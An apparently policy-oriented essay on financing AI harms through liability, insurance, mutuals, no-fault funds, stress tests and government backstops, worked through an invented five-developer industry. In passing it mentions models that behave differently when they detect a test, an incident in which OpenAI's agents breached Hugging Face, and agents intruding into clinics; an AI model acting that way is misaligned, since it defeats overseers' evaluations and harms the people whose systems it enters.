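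If lenders expect the government to cover their losses, a developer can become less careful long before any disaster. Suppose a developer has borrowed $20 billion, and each year there is a 2% chance that the shared flaw causes a disaster in which its lenders lose all of it. They should charge an extra 2% a year, or $400 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would save the developer $200 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $100 million a year. Now suppose the lenders think there is a 75% chance that the government would repay them. They charge only $100 million extra, and the safeguard saves the developer $50 million, half of what it costs. The developer no longer has a financial reason to buy it, even though the government has not spent anything or passed any law.

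Officials could plan to rescue a failing developer's service without rescuing the people who financed it. This would be more credible than announcing that they will never rescue a developer, which lenders may not believe. Since 2010, American law has let regulators take over a large failing financial company, keep its essential operations going, and impose the losses on its shareholders and lenders. A similar law for AI could let an administrator keep hospitals' models running and pay victims from public funds, while the lenders lost their $20 billion. Lenders who expected that loss would again have a reason to charge the full $400 million. The plan would be hardest to carry out if the lenders were large banks, because officials might rescue the developer to protect the banks.

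## Keeping developers careful when losses are shared

A developer whose lenders expect a rescue has less reason to pay for safeguards. Insurance, mutuals and no-fault funds can create the same moral hazard, because they move part of a loss away from the firm that caused it. Sharing losses can also change criminals' behaviour. For example, a company whose insurance covers ransoms may become a more attractive target.

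The harm this does depends on how careful the firm was to begin with. The section on liability described a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the 2% chance of the $40 billion shared flaw, preventing $400 million of expected harm a year. Suppose an insurer could cover the whole loss. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the responsible developer each year.

| Invented developer | No insurance | Full cover, fixed premium | Full cover, premium that follows the risk |
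|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $3 billion | $30 million | $0 | $400 million |
| Able to pay $40 billion | $400 million | $0 | $400 million |

Without insurance, the richer developer would buy a safeguard that the poorer one would not. With a fixed premium, neither buys it. If the premium depends on the developer's risk, both buy it, so insurance makes only the poorer developer more careful.

### When insurance makes firms safer

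Trout generalises this into a framework. Insurance weakens a firm's reasons to take care (moral hazard), and the insurer counters this by pricing the risk, inspecting the firm and setting conditions. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if the insurer's pressure outweighs the moral hazard, an outcome Trout calls a net regulatory effect. An insurer can't improve the conduct of a firm that already takes the right amount of care, so Trout looks for reasons frontier developers might take too little.

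Being judgment-proof is the textbook reason, and Trout stressed it in earlier papers. He now doubts that it is the main reason at the largest companies. His test is whether a developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one firm. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could have. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have needed new money from investors, although Anthropic's reported $131 billion of cash would now be enough. A catastrophe that cost trillions would still bankrupt any of them.

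Trout gives more weight to competition. A start-up that spends faster than it earns is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than through a rare disaster, so it has reason to put capability first. A developer also bears the full cost of its safety research, while rivals can gain much of the benefit by copying it. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, but each company would prefer the others to pay for preventing accidents. Founders may also be overconfident. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, though this doesn't show how much care would be enough.

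An accurate premium would not stop the race between developers, because a developer that can pay for its own disasters already faces their expected cost, and the premium replaces that cost with a bill of about the same size. But an insurer that covers all the rivals can require the same minimum safeguards from each, so that none falls behind by adopting them, and can fund research that benefits them all. This is why Trout favours a specialist insurer or mutual (see the section on pooling), though he does not estimate how much harm it would prevent.

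He expects the worst results from funds that charge a flat levy, such as the American oil spill fund with its tax on each barrel. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. The oil spill fund doesn't rely on the levy alone, since it can also recover money from the company responsible for a spill.

### Evidence from car insurance

American states changed their car insurance laws at different times, which helps researchers isolate the laws' effect on road deaths. Under a no-fault law, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, and most such laws let them sue only when the injury or cost passes a threshold. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault laws made insurance compulsory at the same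 time, so earlier studies measured the two changes together. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits.

They found that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400–3,200 deaths a year nationwide. When they used only the years close to each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because they had far fewer observations.

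They also examined the effect of having insurance at all. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. From this change, they estimated that each one-point drop in that share raised road deaths by 2%. This is surprisingly large, because if the newly insured 1% of drivers had previously caused 1% of deaths, they would have had to become three times as dangerous. They may already have been unusually risky drivers, but the exact figure deserves little confidence. Compulsory insurance had no clear effect on total deaths, perhaps because drivers who stayed illegally uninsured became more careful.

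Researchers disagree about whether no-fault laws raise traffic deaths. Landes found in 1982 that they did, but Zador and Lund got the opposite result in 1986 when they repeated her analysis with more years of data. Two other studies found no significant effect, while Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) found an increase. According to Trout, a 2010 review by the research organisation RAND found no conclusive evidence that no-fault laws raise accident rates. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher minimums for compulsory insurance with higher death rates, but other differences between the states could explain this.

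Some moral hazard among drivers therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Even insured drivers have a reason to be careful, because they risk their own lives. A developer whose model harms strangers has less at stake, so moral hazard could be stronger among developers.

Monitoring can reduce moral hazard. Trout cites research by Jin and Vasserman, who found that drivers became about 30% safer when they let their insurer record their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so careless drivers might respond differently.

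### Evidence from workplaces and fuel tanks

American insurers adjust large employers' workers' compensation premiums to reflect their past claims, while small employers mostly pay an average rate for their industry. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined data on individual workers with government records of workplace deaths. They used differences in benefits between states to estimate that deaths would be about a third higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are a better measure than injuries because generous benefits also encourage workers to report more injuries. But every state they studied had a compensation scheme, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

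Charging employers may be less effective when they can't easily supervise their workers. Coal miners often worked out of sight of any manager, and the economist Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose after American states replaced negligence lawsuits with workers' compensation.

Michigan provides a closer test of a flat levy. The state used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks with a fee on fuel, which was the same however risky a station's tanks were. When the fund ran out of money in the 1990s, station owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied 14 years of records and estimated that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%. A tank's age and construction are easy to check and known to affect leaks, but AI insurers don't yet have such simple indicators.

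### Evidence from banks

Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails. This discourages panics but leaves customers little reason to avoid a reckless bank. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, even after the researchers allowed for economic conditions. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more and where the government ran the scheme, and weaker where legal and regulatory institutions were good.

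Countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt deposit insurance, which makes it hard to tell whether the insurance itself makes banks riskier. Deposit insurance may also do harm in some years and good in others. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that banks in countries with generous schemes were riskier than banks elsewhere before the 2008 crisis but safer during it.

A no-fault fund for AI could have a similar effect on customers. A clinic that expects the fund to pay for any break-in has less reason to choose a careful developer, so the fund may need to make customers bear a small part of each loss.

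### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO, which Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), compares each plant with the best practice elsewhere and grades it. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, who know that an accident at one company could close the others' plants. Operators must now belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, their mutual insurer, and INPO's findings affect the premiums.

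Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because the whole industry joined and government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers before the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals may deal with an industry's shared problems better than investor-owned insurers do, but the shock of the accident could explain the improvement just as well.

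Peer pressure also depended on the government. In one case, INPO forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Peers sometimes prefer to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal bad practices at both companies, and other operators pressed them to settle. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they would find sharing harder.

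### The case against relying on insurers

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make good regulators, partly because competition weakens the incentive to research ways of reducing losses. If an insurer spent $10 million on finding a way to cut a client's losses, a rival could offer the safer client a lower premium without having spent anything on the research. Insurers can also make money without reducing risk, as long as premiums keep up with losses.

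Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply these doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), with cyber insurance as their main evidence. Cyber insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. The insurers long relied on yearly questionnaires that clients filled in themselves. They also had limited leverage, since a client could reject strict demands and look for a more lenient insurer. Premiums depended mainly on features such as a client's size and industry, so better security did little to lower them.

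Liability insurers can also reduce claims by making lawsuits harder to win. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings might become evidence of negligence. This protected the client in court but made it harder to prevent the next attack.

Trout accepts much of this criticism but replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have largely agreed on some required protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even a crude premium limits how much risky activity a firm takes on. A charge of 2 cents a task makes all developers pay more when they expand, though it doesn't reward the careful ones.

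He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to 32.4% of American cyber premiums. But this shows only that insurers charged enough on average, helped by exclusions and low coverage limits, and their clients may have been no safer than before.

Both sides agree that specialist insurers can do better. An insurer with no competitors also keeps the benefit of its own research. But Trout warns that under fault liability such an insurer might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge a firm against the usual practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove this motive and leave less to dispute in court.

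### What an insurer would need to observe

A deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of each loss, requires the least information. The insurer needs to know the size of the loss and whether the developer has bought other cover for its share. If costs follow the log-normal distribution used earlier, a deductible of $100,000 per intrusion would leave the invented developers with about 30% of their $200 million in yearly losses. Deductibles give developers much less reason to guard against the shared flaw. The responsible developer pays the first $1 billion in the invented tower, so halving the 2% chance saves it only $10 million a year on that layer. Raising the deductible would help, but the $3 billion firm couldn't pay much more.

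An insurer can also tie each premium to the developer's own record:

premium = w × own losses + (1 − w) × average losses

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. In the example from the section on compensation, four developers each caused $25 million of harm a year and the fifth caused $100 million, for an average of $40 million. With w at 0, all five pay $40 million, and a developer that prevents a dollar of harm saves only 20 cents, because the five share the benefit. With w at 0.5, the fifth developer pays $70 million, the others pay $32.5 million each, and preventing a dollar of harm saves 60 cents. Charging by kind of task would discourage risky work but would not reward a developer for doing the same work more safely.

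Insurers keep w below 1 because luck affects a developer's record. One of the invented developers with an average record has 200 intrusions a year. Chance alone typically changes that number by about 7%, but it changes the total cost by about 22% because a few intrusions are very expensive. The number of intrusions is therefore a steadier guide than their cost, but to use it the fund needs to know about every claim, the model involved and how many tasks that model performed. The claims should come from victims, because a developer that supplied its own record could lower its premium by not reporting intrusions.

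Inspections can reveal danger before anyone files a claim. An inspector at an AI developer would need to see failed safety tests as well as successful ones, reports of near misses, and a list of the systems that AI agents can reach. They would also need logs of what the agents did in real use, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Conditions of cover require more frequent checks. Suppose a policy requires the developer to isolate its test environments from the internet. The developer could do this for an inspection and reconnect them a week later, so the insurer would need continuous evidence. The insurer must also be willing to cancel the policy if the developer breaks the condition. If cover is compulsory and there is only one insurer, cancelling would shut the developer down, and officials might press the insurer not to do it. Refusing to pay a claim would punish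 the victim for the developer's breach, so it would be better for the insurer to pay the victim and recover the money from the developer.

Recovering money from a reckless developer requires evidence of what its managers knew. The insurer or fund would need internal messages, records of warnings that managers overrode, and the power to question staff. Recovery also fails if the developer has no money left. The law should stop developers from insuring against these repayments, because insured repayments would do little to deter recklessness.

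### Could outside evaluators supply the information?

Evaluators gained unusual access to two developers in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

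Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could probably do much of an inspector's work and check many conditions of cover. At OpenAI, how much they could do would depend on the agreed scope. An evaluator who studies how a model works internally may learn little about how the company isolates its tests. Neither kind of access would reveal what an intrusion cost a clinic, and unlike a court, evaluators can't make managers testify.

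An insurer would also need the unredacted findings and comparable access at every developer it covered. If only the most open companies let evaluators in, they might pay higher premiums than rivals that had hidden the same faults.

Anthropic and OpenAI arranged the access themselves, so the evaluators may not be fully independent. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 crisis. He proposes that an insurer do the checking or hire the evaluator, because the insurer loses money if the assessment is too generous. Weil is criticising proposals for licensed private verifiers, whose approval could help a developer in court. Embedded evaluators who only publish findings probably face less pressure, but they still depend on the developer's cooperation.

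Evaluators may have ties to insurers too. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board. If METR's findings affected premiums, the insurer and METR would have to deal with this conflict of interest. Developers' staff might also speak less freely if their answers could raise the premium. INPO's inspections have continued even though the findings affect nuclear operators' premiums, but operators can't get NEIL's insurance without being inspected.

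### Pricing an event that has not happened

Insurers can learn very little from past claims about the chance of the shared flaw. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster each year and another has a 2% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about 82%. If an insurer initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either type, ten years without a disaster would raise its estimate of the chance that the developer was the safer type to only 52.5%. After 50 years, the estimate would be about 62%, but by then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

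If premiums fell after every year without a disaster, they would be lowest just before the first one. Long delays between a mistake and its consequences cause a similar problem. Insurers paid for asbestos illnesses decades after workers had breathed in the dust, when higher premiums could no longer change what the employer had done. A thief who steals a model's weights might also wait years to use them.

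Weil would instead base premiums on what an insurer can see beforehand: the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. Developers that were hard to assess would pay more, giving them a reason to be open. A new frontier training run, a release of open weights, or capabilities beyond those already tested would prompt a new assessment. This is a reasonable start, but nobody has shown how much each factor changes the chance of a disaster.

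Trout argues that insurers can price rare disasters that they knowingly cover. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. He considers the insurers' figure roughly right, but serious accidents are so rare that the record is hardly enough to confirm this. If one accident has been observed, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, more than a 200-fold range. Trout also acknowledges that insurers failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

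### Why direct rules are still needed

Even an insurer that knew the exact risk would count only the losses it had to pay. The invented tower covers $15 billion of the $40 billion loss, so a safeguard that halves the 2% chance would save the tower's contributors a combined $150 million a year. They would gain by adopting it at a cost of $100 million, but the $3 billion firm alone would not. At a cost of $200 million, the contributors would reject it, even though it would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year. A safety rule could require the safeguard at either cost.

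Weil agrees that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough catastrophe would leave the insurer unable to pay the damages too. He wants public oversight to cover those risks, but expects that many precautions against ordinary losses will also reduce them. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports his argument in the case of containment, since the same weakness could also lead to a much worse escape. His argument is less convincing for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no earlier, smaller claims to learn from.

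Regulators may know less than developers about which safeguards work, and successful private oversight could discourage governments from building expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but notes that private and public rules can support each other. American car insurers, for instance, lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

Nuclear operators take INPO's inspections seriously partly because the federal regulator can revoke their licences. An AI mutual would need similar support from the government. If it cancelled a reckless member's cover, the member could carry on uninsured unless the law required developers to have cover and an agency enforced that requirement.

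## Choosing and combining the schemes

A mutual that relies on a government agency to enforce its rules already combines two schemes. A complete regime has to combine more, because frequent small losses and rare disasters need different sources of money, and money can't repair some harms.

### Matching schemes to harms

The table adds a fifth option to the four templates: direct limits on what developers may build or release, including legally required safeguards.

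| Kind of harm | Capital buffers | Stress tests | Pooled insurance | No-fault funds | Direct limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, small and independent | Small buffer | Low priority | Optional | Main scheme | Basic safeguards, no ban |
| Frequent, with doubtful cause | Only within the fund | Test the fund | Poor fit | Main scheme | Logs and safeguards |
| Rare and correlated | First layer only | Essential | Main scheme | Handles claims but can't finance them | Required safeguards |
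| Beyond compensation | No use | Test models, not finances | No use | No use | Main scheme |

For the invented industry's small intrusions, a buffer of $52 million is enough in all but about one year in 200. A stress test would add little, because a bad year costs only slightly more than an average one. Insurers could cover these losses, but developers can already predict and pay them. A no-fault fund suits the victims best, since a lawsuit could cost more than many of them lost. A ban would be disproportionate, because the intrusions cost 2 cents a task and most tasks are presumably worth more than that to customers.

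Fraud is harder to handle when it is unclear whether AI was involved. Liability insurance fits poorly because, under the usual standard of proof, developers would often owe nothing. A no-fault fund can pay every victim and use statistics only to divide the cost. The buffer should belong to this fund, since a developer's own buffer doesn't help when no victim can prove a claim. A stress test can check whether the fund would cope if fraud doubled. Regulators can also make developers keep logs and block mass-produced scam messages, since neither rule depends on tracing a particular fraud.

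A buffer large enough to cover the $40 billion loss from the shared flaw would cost the developers $2 billion a year, so buffers should cover only the first layer of such a loss. Stress tests are essential because they show whether all five developers could pay at once. Pooling can raise larger sums through retrospective premiums, which cost little until a disaster happens. A no-fault fund could use simplified rules to process 200,000 claims, but its levy would not raise enough to pay them. The law should also require worthwhile safeguards, because the tower's contributors would otherwise pay for only part of the harm that a safeguard prevents.

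Buffers, insurance and no-fault funds can't make up for human extinction, so testing a developer's finances doesn't help. Testing a model may reveal dangerous abilities beforehand, but only direct limits can stop the activity before the harm occurs.

American politicians have proposed several such limits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan to bar developers from releasing covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet federal standards. A separate bill, H.R. 9925, provides for emergency orders. According to PolicyRisk, violating one could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. A developer that defied an order for a year could owe $3.65 billion, which is more than the smallest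 invented developer is worth, so the prison term might be the stronger deterrent.

*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a test that weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The test is reasonable when someone can estimate the probabilities. For a risk of extinction, the law would also have to assign the burden of proof to either the developer or the government when nobody can estimate them.

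### The invented example from start to finish

Suppose the law creates a no-fault fund for small intrusions and a mutual for the shared flaw, with a government backstop above the mutual. In an ordinary year, the five developers pay the no-fault fund 2.3 cents a task, or $230 million. The fund pays about 1,000 victims a total of $200 million and spends the rest on administration. The developers also pay the mutual $400 million a year until its fund reaches $4 billion. If the government charges $500 million a year for the backstop, the total is $1.13 billion, or 11.3 cents a task. The total falls to 7.3 cents a task once the mutual's fund is full.

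Then the shared flaw causes its $40 billion loss. The responsible developer is the one worth $3 billion. It pays the first $1 billion, but customers leave and it goes bankrupt before paying its retrospective premium.

| Invented tower | All developers pay | Responsible developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer's first layer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Mutual's fund | $4 billion | $4 billion |
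| Retrospective premiums | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Left uncovered | $25 billion | $27 billion |

Without a backstop, a clinic that lost $200,000 would receive $65,000 if all victims shared the money in proportion to their losses. It would have received $75,000 if every developer had paid.

With a backstop, the government borrows the missing money and pays the clinic in full. If it charged no fee in advance, it has to recover the money afterwards. Recovering $25 billion over ten years would add 25 cents a task, before interest, to the 2 cents for ordinary harm. After the bankruptcy, the four surviving developers and their customers would pay the full 27 cents.

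A stress test would have identified the weak member beforehand. Making that developer set aside $2 billion would cost it $100 million a year. The mutual has only a 2% chance each year of needing the money, so the government could instead guarantee the premium for a fee of $40 million. The guarantee is cheaper, but taxpayers would lose if the true chance were higher than 2%.

### Where combined schemes break

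Two laws may define an incident differently. H.R. 9925 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's bill requires at least 100 deaths but adds them up over 12 months. If a model killed 60 people in one accident, it would exceed the federal threshold but not the Institute's threshold for deaths. If it killed ten people a month for a year in separate accidents, it would meet only the Institute's. The text published by the New York State Senate defines property to include intangible property, which could cover stolen data, while the Institute's bill doesn't define the word. An insurance policy written to match one law could therefore leave a developer uninsured under another.

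More state laws may widen these differences. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Massachusetts lawmakers were seeking the strictest state safeguards in the country. A federal law could impose a single definition. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. If a federal law removed a right to compensation under state law without replacing it, victims would be worse off than under the conflicting definitions.

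Two bodies can also count the same reserve. Suppose each invented developer holds $2 billion in safe assets. A financial regulator counts it as a capital buffer, and the mutual counts it as security for the retrospective premium. The industry then seems to have $20 billion when it has only $10 billion. If a developer uses its buffer to survive a loss of customers, the mutual loses its security. A public register of pledged assets, like the registers that record mortgages on houses, would let each body check whether another already had a claim on the money.

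A no-fault fund that pays before anyone has settled liability may be unable to recover the money. If the fund pays a clinic $200,000 and takes over its legal claim, it normally also takes over the limits on that claim. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's fees. If the clinic was a customer that paid $30,000 a year, the fund might recover no more than $30,000. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would create another obstacle by presuming that a developer or deployer was not liable for certain harms if a licensed private body had verified its system. Only clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment could defeat the presumption, so proof of ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

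The clinic could even lose its own insurance coverage by claiming from the fund. According to CSIS, one insurer's exclusion applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the clinic tells the fund that an AI agent stole its records and its patients then sue, the insurer could use that statement to refuse to defend the clinic. The law that creates the fund should prevent insurers from using applications to the fund in this way.

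When harm crosses borders, the rules must specify whether the tower pays foreign victims. If $16 billion of the $40 billion loss falls abroad and all victims share the tower's $15 billion in proportion to their losses, each recovers 37.5%. If only domestic victims may claim, they recover 62.5% and foreign victims get nothing. The international nuclear agreements generally forbid discrimination by nationality or residence, but no comparable agreement exists for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that countries have different standards of compensation and that some have weak courts and insurance markets. A government is also unlikely to let a backstop funded by its taxpayers pay large sums abroad unless other governments promise to do the same.

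### Open models with nobody left to pay

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. If the local company has no money and the developer has shut down, patients have nobody to sue.

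The no-fault fund could cover small harms of this kind. If open models caused another 100 small intrusions a year, at a cost of $20 million, the five developers' levy would rise by 0.2 cents a task. The developers could reasonably object to paying for a competitor's free product, but the amount is small enough for a legislature to impose or for taxpayers to cover.

If an open model caused the $40 billion loss and its developer had already gone out of business, nobody would pay the first $1 billion. The mutual might refuse to pay anything, because that developer was never a member. Even if the law made the mutual pay, its fund and the five retrospective premiums would provide only $14 billion.

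A regulator could demand a deposit before a developer publishes the weights. Holding $1 billion for the five years of liability in the Future of Life Institute's bill would cost about $250 million, so only the richest developers could publish. Without a deposit, the five-year rule would do little if the developer closed after two years. The decision before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one the developer can withdraw. Cantwell's framework calls for separate standards for open models, but these would not stop people downloading a model published in another country. A sensible rule would leave most open models alone and restrict only those that tests show could help cause a catastrophe. Researchers would still lose access to some useful models.

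### An order of work

Legislators can't build all these schemes at once. A practical order is incident reporting, then liability rules, stress tests and compulsory pooling, with the backstop last. Legislators should not wait for any of these steps before limiting models that might cause irreparable harm.

Reporting takes little effort, and every later step uses the reports. CSIS argues that it is also safer than reporting software flaws, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a model invented a medical billing code. This holds for ordinary mistakes, but a detailed account of how an agent broke into a clinic could help attackers and should stay confidential. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in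 October a new federal task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify the penalty. Regulators should also require companies to report the number of tasks performed.

Another reason to begin with reporting is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international proposals up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest American ones failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

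Liability rules come next because an insurer can't price a liability that the law may not recognise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak and that there are few precedents. Haykel describes one from 2024, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal ruled on the liability of the company that used the chatbot, not of a model's developer. A House Democrat has since proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

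Once the law specifies who owes what, a regulator can test whether those liable could pay. New York may be well placed to try this because its AI law gives a role to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The tests should come before compulsory pooling because they show how large a retrospective premium each member of the pool could afford. A no-fault fund for small harms can begin earlier, as soon as the law specifies who pays the levy.

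The backstop comes last so that public money adds to the industry's own money instead of replacing it. If the government promised to cover the whole $40 billion at the start, developers would have little reason to form a mutual. CSIS also warns that Congress can't set the terms of a backstop responsibly without loss data.

### The case against waiting

This order could leave victims unprotected for years. If each of the five steps took a year, the shared flaw would have about a 9.6% chance of causing its loss before the backstop was ready. Regulators would also learn little from the wait about how likely that flaw is.

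Trout and colleagues reject the insurance industry's usual approach of offering limited cover and expanding it as data accumulate. They report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, or 64-fold in two years at that rate, so old loss records come from very different systems. They want insurers to rely more on tests of current systems, much as cyber insurers can learn from experts who try to break into a client's network.

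They also warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 11, when construction projects stalled and airlines stopped flying. Most of the trillions would be lost output, which none of the funds described here would pay for. But cover arranged in advance might keep businesses operating.

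Their argument is strongest for the parts of the regime that need the least data. The regulator can cap retrospective premiums at what members can afford without knowing the probability of disaster, so compulsory pooling could start with rough figures while reporting improves. Congress could also adopt a temporary backstop with a clear trigger and a fee. The fee should rise each year until the industry's own layers are in place, so that developers don't profit from delay.

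### A checklist for judging a bill

A non-exhaustive search found no 2026 bill or law that requires AI developers to show they can pay for the harm they cause. The closest proposal it found was the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm.

| Question | The Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|
| Does it say who owes the money, and on what proof? | Yes. Frontier developers are strictly liable, and it is no defence that the model acted autonomously. |
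| Must developers show they can pay? | No. They need no insurance, bond or reserve. |
| Does it keep money for victims and count it only once? | No. It creates no reserve, and state fines could compete with victims' claims. |
| Can ordinary victims get paid? | Partly. They can join class actions and ignore arbitration clauses, but only after catastrophic harm. |
| Does it provide for losses above what developers can pay? | No. |
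| Do its definitions match reporting laws? | No. It adds up deaths over 12 months, while the main American reporting laws look at single incidents. |
| Does it deal with foreign victims and open models? | Partly. It could reach harm abroad from a model available in the state, and it has a five-year rule for open models. |
| Do safer developers pay less? | Only if they cause less harm or can afford the damages they would otherwise owe. |
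| Can it prevent harm that money can't repair? | Unclear. The attorney general can seek an injunction, but perhaps only after catastrophic harm. |

The bill does make it somewhat more likely that victims will find a defendant with money. It extends liability to companies that control a developer's daily decisions about its models, so a rich parent company could have to pay for a poor subsidiary, but it exempts passive investors. The attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. When a developer can't pay everyone, the law should rank victims' claims ahead of these penalties.

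The Illinois bill SB 3444, which would shield developers from most liability for catastrophes, fails at the first question. According to its synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could meet the bill's publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Requiring such a developer to carry insurance would achieve little, because the insurer would rarely owe anything.

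The Future of Life Institute's bill would be easier to repair, because it already creates the debt. A legislature could amend it to require each developer to prove every year that it could pay a fixed sum, through insurance, a mutual or assets that other creditors can't reach. In the invented example, that sum might be $3 billion, enough for the first layer and the retrospective premium. Setting that aside would take everything the smallest developer is worth, so it would have to find a guarantor, merge with a rival or stop training frontier models. The legislature should therefore decide in advance whether to accept a more concentrated industry in exchange for one that can pay.
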